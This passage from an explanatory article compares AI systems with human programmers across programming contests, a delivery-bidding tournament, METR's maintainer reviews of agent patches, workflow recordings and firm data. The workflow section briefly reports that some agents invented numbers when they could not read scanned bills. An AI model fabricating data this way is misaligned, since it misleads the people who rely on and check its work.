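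About half of IOI contestants win a medal, and roughly one in twelve wins gold. Raising the limit therefore moved the same system from just below a bronze medal to around the 92nd percentile.

The pass@k formula explains the jump. If one in 1,000 candidates solves a subtask, 50 random submissions have about a 5% chance of including a correct one, while 10,000 almost certainly include one.

A system that could identify its best programs wouldn't need the higher submission limit, because IOI counts the best result on each subtask and one good program per subtask is enough. The 2025 problems had between 2 and 12 subtasks each, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). If the 2024 problems were similar, perfect selection from the same candidates would have earned at least 362 points with 50 submissions. OpenAI's selection method gained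 57 points over random choice, out of a possible 206.

The score of 213 is the right one to compare with human scores, because contestants also have to judge their own work. The score of 362 is relevant only when someone has a complete set of tests and can try every candidate. Under the 2026 rule of one submission per minute, 10,000 submissions to a single problem would take almost seven days.

Selection also helped o1-ioi in simulated contests on CodeForces, a programming contest website. Its rating rose from the 93rd percentile to the 96th when it discarded programs that failed the public tests, and to the 98th with the full selection method.

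OpenAI's next model, o3, needed much less help. For each problem in the 2024 olympiad, it generated about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold threshold, under the ordinary submission limit. During its reasoning, it often checked a fast program by comparing its output with that of a slow, simple one that was easy to get right. OpenAI ran this test after the olympiad, but the model's training data ended before the contest.

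Submissions also provide feedback. Ficek and colleagues' method submits ten programs at a time and gives the model their subtask scores and some of the programs before the model writes the next batch. On the 2025 olympiad problems, their larger model averaged 304 points with a single program per problem, 344 after ten submissions and 502 after fifty. It passed the gold threshold of 438.3 in the third round, so it needed 30 submissions rather than 20 to reach gold. Without feedback, the model needed 200 submissions per problem to reach a similar score of 505.

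The kind of feedback also matters. At ICPC, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, the same method raised the model's average from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved out of 12 and then produced no further gains.

Reports of such results should specify whether the submission limit applies to each problem or each subtask. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) says a similar method follows the official IOI rules, but the method allows up to 50 rounds per subtask, whereas the olympiad allows 50 submissions per problem. Unless the system also caps the total, a problem with six subtasks could receive 300 submissions.

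### The 2025 contests

In 2025, AI systems moved from the middle of the field to the top.

| Contest | AI entry | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | OpenAI, several general models | Sixth | First |
| ICPC World Finals | OpenAI, GPT-5 and an experimental model | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| ICPC World Finals | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
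| AtCoder heuristic final | OpenAI, one unnamed model | Second | First |

At the olympiad, OpenAI's system competed in a separate online track with the same time limit and 50 submissions per problem. Only five of the 330 contestants scored higher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025).

For the ICPC, OpenAI's experimental model chose which of GPT-5's programs to submit, and these programs solved eleven problems. The experimental model solved the last problem itself, on the ninth submission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time, but penalty time only breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems. An OpenAI researcher told the software developer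 Simon Willison (2025) that OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access.

Google's Gemini worked remotely under the organizers' guidance. It started ten minutes after the teams and had the same five hours. In the standings published by CPHOF (2025), an archive of contest results, one team solved 11 problems and two solved 10, so Gemini, with 10, would have placed between second and fourth. Gemini solved Problem C within half an hour, though no university team solved it, according to Google DeepMind (2025). A problem's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, even in a contest.

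AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) gave entrants ten hours to work on a single optimization problem. They had to wait five minutes between submissions, so each could submit about 120 times. Only the last submission counted, and the judge ran it on inputs it hadn't used before. These rules leave little room for an AI entry to gain by submitting many guesses.

OpenAI's model ran for the full ten hours without human help and led for most of that time, but Dębiak overtook it near the end. OpenAI says it doesn't train its systems for particular contests, though heise online describes this model as specially adapted. OpenAI also sponsored the event.

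Another company, Sakana AI, entered its agent in AtCoder's regular online contests. In May 2025 the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Sakana AI reports that the agent later won another contest against 804 people, using several companies' models and $1,300 of computing.

### The 2026 contests

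In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favor people, but the AI entry "completely demolished" the human contestants, in Dębiak's words. He guesses that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The rules barred submissions overnight, which gave people time to sleep, but such a ban doesn't by itself stop an AI system from computing.

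AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems in the algorithm final, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and the 12 people left two of the problems unsolved.

The system had no internet access. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold that let it use more computing power. It still struggled with the hardest problems, and solved one only after about three hours and several failed attempts. On earlier contests it had usually solved every problem in under an hour.

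A month later, Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold threshold of 361.12 and the 498.27 scored by Xu Qiwen of China, the best of nearly 400 contestants. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports Xu's score. According to Ficek and colleagues, no AI system was previously known to have beaten the top contestant on an olympiad's problems.

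The system had the same time limit, internet ban and submission limit as the contestants. In the last of its five rounds, it generated 1,000 programs per problem, tested them on 100 inputs it had created, and submitted the ten that ranked highest. At the average length of its answers to the 2025 problems, the five rounds would take about 150 million tokens per problem. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of systems under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources.

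The olympiad's organizers did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. A company can withhold a bad result from such a run, so published results may be better than typical ones. But Ficek and colleagues also ran a simpler version of the system five times after the contest. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. Even the worst run scored far above the gold threshold, though it would have finished just behind Xu, so first place wasn't guaranteed.

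ICPC has no result for 2026 yet. The organizers had scheduled the World Finals in Dubai for November, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

### Programs that compete with one another

The AtCoder heuristic final scored each program separately, but *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) had programs compete against each other. Each program ran a delivery company with two vehicles. In every match, two companies bid for 50 parcels one at a time, and the lower bidder won the parcel and was paid its bid for delivering it. Each company then planned its routes, and the one with the higher profit won the match.

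A good bid depends on the parcels a company already has, those that may come later, and what the rival is likely to do. If a vehicle is already driving from Zurich to Geneva, a second parcel on that route costs almost nothing to deliver. A company may even bid below cost early on so that later parcels on the same route are cheap to deliver.

Unit tests can't contain the right answer to such a problem, because the best bid depends on the opponent. The simulation still checks that a company delivers every parcel it won, respects its vehicles' capacity and keeps to the time limits, but the score comes from matches. Danassis and Goel had each pair of 57 programs play two matches. The programs swapped companies for the second match so that neither gained from better vehicles. They ran 12 of these tournaments on simplified maps of four countries, for a total of 38,304 matches.

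The drawback of scoring by matches is that a program's rank depends on its opponents. Suppose program A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If the field has one copy of each, they tie. If it has three copies of C instead, A wins one of its four matches and B wins three of four, though neither program has changed.

Language models wrote 40 of the programs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each wrote two with each of five prompting methods. Students in a graduate course at the Swiss university EPFL wrote 12 in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and laboratory staff wrote five simple ones for reference.

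Students' programs took the top five places. The best won 97% of its matches, while the best model-written program came sixth with 85%. Thirty-three of the 40 model-written programs finished below a simple reference program that estimates an average delivery cost and bids that amount for every parcel.

The pooled figure combines models with very different results. Six of GPT-5's ten programs finished above that reference program, as did eight of the 12 students' programs but only one program by any other model. Results also varied widely between runs. With the same prompting method, one GPT-5 program won 75% of its matches and another won 22%. Thousands of matches measure each program's performance precisely, but two programs per method are too few to predict reliably how good a model's next one will be.

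The students were better prepared than the models. They were taking a course about this kind of program and had two to three weeks for the assignment, alongside their other coursework. They had probably practiced the delivery part separately, since the course had template code for it. Danassis and Goel tried to compensate by putting the assignment, the lecture slides and common pitfalls from lab sessions into one of the prompts. That gave the models much of the same written information, but not weeks to try out ideas.

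The selection of programs also favored the students. Eight of the 12 student programs had done best in the course's own tournament, and the other four had won the most matches against the reference programs. The models' programs only had to run without known bugs.

The debugging procedure, however, favored the models. Danassis and Goel returned error messages to each model until it had fixed every bug found, and started again if it couldn't fix one. They did not debug the students' code, and counted each crash as a defeat. The fourth-placed student's program lost 105 matches, 69 of them through crashes.

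Danassis and Goel also asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning student's code. The revised program won 80% of its matches and came tenth. A developer would normally play the new version against the old one before replacing it, and a coding agent with access to the simulator could do the same.

The tournament therefore shows that trained students who spent weeks on the problem usually beat 2025 models that wrote a program from a prompt, but not that people are better at strategic programming when both sides can practice. OpenAI's win in the 2026 heuristic final makes a human advantage over current systems unlikely, although AtCoder's problem had no opponents to outbid. A better test would give agents the course material and the simulator, let them use practice matches to choose one program to enter, and compare them with a random sample of students.

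### What a contest rank measures

A high rank is strong evidence of skill at finding an algorithm for a short, fully specified problem and writing a correct program for it within hours. The 2026 results show that the best AI systems have overtaken the best people at this, provided they can use far more computing power.

Specialized training can give a model a high contest rank without similar gains on other tasks. Ficek and colleagues trained a small model on their contest problems and raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad from 22% to 49%. The small model then slightly outscored a version of their large model that lacked this training and used about 18 times as many parameters per token. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply beyond competitive programming.

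OpenAI's paper offers some evidence that contest skill and ordinary software skill improve together. From o1 to o3, the CodeForces rating rose from 1,673 to 2,724, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose by 22.8 percentage points. But o3 also had much more training overall, which could have improved both.

Contests leave out some of what work in an existing codebase requires. A contestant starts with an empty file and never has to maintain the program. The problem statement contains every rule, so a contest has nothing like the parser project's old discussion thread. Readability doesn't affect the judge's verdict.

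A codebase also has no judge that can test 50 programs without taking up people's time. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to grade a solution, so grading 50 candidates for one bug would take them almost three hours, far longer than most of the repairs took them. An agent that depends on many submissions loses much of its advantage on a codebase, unless it can pick a good candidate by itself.

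Success in programming contests may not carry over to work like the SWE-CoWork assignments. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than the one that won at AtCoder, completed less than a tenth of those assignments.

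## Workflow and the review of finished work

In a codebase, a reviewer comments on a patch and the author revises it, often more than once, whereas the judge's verdict in a programming contest is final. Greptile (2026), a company that sells a code review tool, reports that pull requests written by people went through an average of 2.21 review cycles before merging. The average was 1.27 for changes of fewer than ten lines and 3.54 for changes of a thousand lines or more.

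Most benchmarks leave this process out: the agent submits one patch, which passes or fails. OpenAI notes that people created open-source issues and pull requests to collaborate, often through long exchanges. A benchmark task taken from such an exchange keeps the first message and the final tests but omits the conversation between them. In the parser example, a reviewer who could only accept or reject the maintainer's patch would have had to accept the unclear variable name or reject a working fix.

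In everyday use, agents revise their work too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by people and agents in the same projects. About 26% of human review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests were more likely to succeed when reviewers engaged with them, although reviewers may put more effort into patches that already look promising. Submitting work only once, without revising it, is therefore unusual for both agents and people.

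### METR's 2025 review of agents' patches

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested an agent on 18 real issues from two of the projects in its first productivity trial. The maintainers had already resolved these issues, taking 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours.

METR tried to give the agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, what the maintainers had. For each issue, METR built and tested an environment from the version of the code the maintainer had started with, so the agent didn't have to install anything. METR also read every issue to check that solving it required no private knowledge. The agent couldn't see the maintainers' tests, and METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

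The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. METR then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged none fit to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
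| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

For one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. The function worked correctly, but it didn't use a helper the project already had, and it repeated unnecessary checks. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

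METR estimated that the patches needed an average of 42 minutes of repairs each, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. The maintainers had needed 1.3 hours to do the whole job, so even a failed patch may be a useful start, but the estimated savings may not appear in practice. METR's staff made the estimates with the finished human solution in front of them, and a maintainer would also need time to find out what was wrong. Developers in METR's first trial took longer when they could use AI.

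A reviewer could have pointed out many of the defects, such as missing documentation, in a sentence. The maintainers' times included changes they made after review, but the agent never received any review comments. The result therefore shows that this agent's first submissions weren't ready to merge in two projects with very high standards, but not how many would have been ready after one round of review. Stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

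### METR's 2026 study with maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people.

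The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. The projects' automatic checks couldn't run on these old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had instructed the agents to write proper ones.

Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, after a correction for noise in their decisions. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The reasons ranged from untidy code to patches that broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when measured by tests, but about 8 minutes when measured by maintainers' decisions.

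METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. Maintainers looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This suggests strict tests didn't distort the result much, though METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random.

The August study's result of zero out of four does not necessarily conflict with an acceptance rate of about one half. If each patch had an even chance of acceptance, all four would fail about 6% of the time. The rules also differed. All four patches had too few tests of their own, which METR counted as a fault in August but told maintainers to overlook in March.

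### Correcting for the human acceptance rate

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged every one. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so METR attributes some of the refusals to subjective judgments about final details. An agent whose patches were as good as the human ones would also score about 68%. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

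The same calculation works for the average of all five models. METR reports an average gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it. If *T* is the share of tasks on which agents pass the tests and *M* is the share on which maintainers accept the patch, then

*T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − *M* / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *M* / 0.68 − *M* = 10.7, so *M* is about 22.7% and *T* about 57.6%.

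| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, before correction | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 |
| Original human patches | 100% | 68% | 32 |
| Agents, relative to the human patches | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 |

With the correction, the estimated share of the agents' passing patches that maintainers refuse because of their quality falls from about 61% to about 42%.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. The formula for errors in tests also applies to errors by reviewers. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% means that (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, of the agent's patches are good, instead of the 50% found by dividing by 0.68.

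The 68% is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the corrected score in METR's example could be from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

A larger problem in comparing agents with people is that the human patches were finished work. Developers could usually revise them in response to comments before merging, while the agents submitted once. METR warns, "We are not comparing AI to humans in equal conditions." It also thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the agents' quality problems.

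The effect could be large. If maintainers would have accepted only 45% of the human authors' first drafts, an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would be at 76% of the human level, not 50%. METR didn't review first drafts, so its study doesn't show the real rate. It is still good evidence that passing SWE-bench's tests is a much lower standard than satisfying a maintainer.

### What blinding removes

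Hiding the author's identity matters because reviewers normally know it and respond to it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the outcome depended mainly on attributes of the submitter, for both people and agents.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines pull requests that people and agents submitted to the same maintainers in five projects. Maintainers or authors merged 80% of the human pull requests and 41% of the agents'. In one case, the same code deletion went through under a human author's name but stalled under a bot account.

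Much of that gap comes from permissions. Someone other than the author approved 53% of the human pull requests and 35% of the agents', and almost all the approved ones were merged in both groups. Among unapproved pull requests, 61% of the human ones were merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of the agents'. If unapproved human pull requests had been merged at the agents' rate, the overall human merge rate would have been about 57%, and the gap would have shrunk from 39 points to 16.

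Another study suggests that disclosure itself may have a drawback. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. It separates agents' pull requests that disclose the agent's involvement from "silent" ones that don't.

| Author | Merge rate | Difference from people in the same project, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.9% | – |
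| Silent agent | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agent | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Silent agents' work is merged more often than people's overall but less often within the same project, presumably because silent agents are more common in projects that merge nearly everything. The 6.4-point difference between silent and disclosed agents roughly indicates how much disclosure reduces the chance of a merge, but it could also arise because people disclose agents' involvement more often on some kinds of work than others.

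Blinding removes the effects of the author's name, reputation and permission to merge. But METR acknowledges that maintainers may still have recognized typical features of AI-written code, or remembered human patches that their own projects had merged. Remembering a patch could have made them more willing to accept it, which would make the 68% too high and the corrected scores too low.

Researchers could check for reviewer bias by asking reviewers to guess who wrote each patch. If reviewers more often accept patches they think a human wrote, even when they guess wrong, their beliefs about authorship are affecting their decisions.

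Blinding also makes the review less realistic, because a maintainer has good reason to care whether an author will answer questions and repair the code next year. And blinding the final review cannot remove the benefit of help that a human author received from earlier reviewers.

### Recording how people and agents work

A finished patch doesn't show how its author produced it. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded the process as well as the finished work. They gave 16 office and software tasks to 48 freelancers, three per task, and to four agents: ChatGPT's agent, Manus, and OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

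A recording tool captured the freelancers' screens and their mouse and keyboard actions. A language model then grouped the actions of people and agents into steps, each with a goal such as cleaning a data file, and matched the steps of different workers. About 75% of steps matched between people and agents. The figure was about 84% when comparing only agents that reached the end of a task with people who worked without AI.

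The workflows were much less similar in their details. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, while people often used graphical tools such as Excel and PowerPoint. People also reread the instructions during long tasks. When some agents couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, they made numbers up. Checking the finished spreadsheet's format would not have revealed this.

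| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks that both completed | – | 88.3% less than people |
| Average cost per task | $24.79 | $0.94 (OpenHands with GPT-4o), $2.39 (with Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Success, all tasks | 84.6% | 47.3% |
| Success, engineering tasks | 91.7% | 25.0% |

The success rates include partial credit for intermediate checkpoints. The very large engineering gap comes from only four tasks, which involved setting up and operating software more than writing it. One was to get a database server running, and another was to repair a broken development setup. ChatGPT's agent had trouble opening the test websites, probably because of security restrictions, so part of the gap is due to a difference in environment.

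The freelancers could use any software, so they worked in close to their best conditions. About a quarter of their recorded workflows involved AI tools. Those who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. The freelancers chose whether and how to use AI, so differences in expertise could also explain the gap.

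The cost comparison leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work. METR (2026) argues that the cost of a result should ideally include everything spent on it. Suppose an employer has OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 attempt each task, pays someone to check the result, and hires a freelancer to redo the failures. Each attempt costs $2.39. If the agent's overall success rate of 50.3% is treated as the share of tasks it completes, the freelancer adds an average of $12.32 per task (49.7% of $24.79). Compared with paying a freelancer $24.79 for every task, the employer saves money only if checking costs less than about $10 per task. Using the agent would still save money on work that is easy to check, but far less than the 90% reduction in the headline figures.

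### What workplace records can show

Company records cover far more work than any experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, assigned tasks and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

Chen and Stratton use difference-in-differences, which compares changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't adopted them yet. Suppose engineers at one firm write 100 lines a day before it adopts agents and 150 afterwards, while engineers at a firm without agents go from 100 to 120. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 30 lines a day. This estimate is right only if both firms would have followed the same trend without agents. Chen and Stratton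 argue that this is plausible because the time firms need for security checks, legal approval and pilots varies for reasons unrelated to their growth.

| Outcome | Effect of adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 30% more |
| Saved changes (commits) | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more |
| Tasks resolved and projects completed | Small increases, not statistically significant |

For finished work, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Larger tasks could have hidden a real increase, but Chen and Stratton found no change in how long the average task should take an engineer. They attribute the difference to a bottleneck in code review. Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and more changes needed revision. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research with a similar result, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release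 as much new software.

Other evidence on the review burden is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In Greptile's data, however, Claude's pull requests averaged 2.19 cycles to merge, almost the same as people's, while Codex's averaged 2.46. These averages exclude unmerged pull requests.

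Chen and Stratton measure the effect of adopting agents at a firm, not whether an agent is better than a developer. Every firm in the data has developers before and after adoption, and no agent works alone. Some engineers at an adopting firm may never use the agents. If 60% of the engineers use them and each of those writes 50% more code, the firm's total code output rises by 30%.

The same records could also come from an excellent agent whose patches wait for overworked reviewers or from a poor agent whose patches keep coming back for repairs. Either agent would increase the amount of code without increasing finished work. The increase in revisions suggests that quality is part of the problem, but it doesn't show how the developers' own patches would have fared on the same tasks. To rank agents against developers, researchers would have to assign tasks to each at random and have the same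 people review the results.

### Designs that equalize workflow

Researchers can equalize workflow by giving developers and agents one submission each, giving them the same number of review rounds, or letting both continue until a maintainer accepts the patch. In an invented example, maintainers accept 50% of developers' first submissions and 55% of an agent's. After each round of comments and revision, they accept 60% of the developers' remaining patches but only 30% of the agent's.

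| Rule | Developers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One submission | 50% accepted | 55% accepted |
| One round of revision | 80% accepted | 68.5% accepted |
| Two rounds of revision | 92% accepted | 78% accepted |
| Continue until accepted | $288 per patch | $82 per patch |

The last row assumes that each review costs $30. A developer's first draft costs $200 and each revision $40, while the agent's cost $5 and $1. A developer's patch needs 1.83 reviews on average and the agent's needs 2.5. The agent does better than the developer when each gets one submission and worse when both can revise, but its cost per accepted patch is still much lower.

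**One submission for both** is the easiest design to run and to blind. But a developer who knows there will be no second chance will probably check their work more carefully than usual, so METR's note on metrics recommends telling both sides their budget and the scoring rule. As a cheaper alternative, reviewers could judge agents' patches alongside the first drafts of human pull requests, which version histories often preserve. This would be somewhat unfair to the developers, who wrote those drafts expecting comments.

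A benchmark could also make such reviews cheaper. For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers turn their standards for merging into scoring rules for 150 tasks. A patch gets zero if it breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. The launch report includes no human baseline, so it doesn't show how an outside developer's first submission would score. Researchers could find out by paying contractors to attempt a sample of the tasks.

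Giving both sides **the same number of review rounds** is closer to real work and tests whether each can use criticism. But review comments differ in how much of the solution they reveal. A reviewer who writes "check for an open quotation mark," for example, has solved most of a parser bug. Researchers could limit reviewers' time per round and have them comment without knowing whether an agent or a developer wrote the patch. The researchers would also have to delay the agent's replies, because a complete revision after two minutes would reveal its author.

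**Continuing until acceptance** means revising all work until it meets the same standard, then comparing the time or money it took. METR suggests such a study at the end of its March report, but its *Notes* page listed no such follow-up as of mid-November 2026. Some patches will never be good enough, so researchers need a stopping rule and must count the abandoned patches. They also have to include reviewers' time, or an agent that leaves most of the work to the reviewer could look faster or cheaper than it is.

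One experiment could provide most of these results if it recorded the maintainer's decision after every round. To see whether people write rougher first drafts when they expect comments, researchers could tell a random half of the developers that they have only one submission. With 100 tasks, one developer and one agent per task, and up to three reviews of each patch, maintainers would do at most 600 reviews. Maintainers averaged 3.5 minutes when grading solutions in METR's own repository. At that rate, 600 reviews would take 35 hours, although writing useful comments would take longer.
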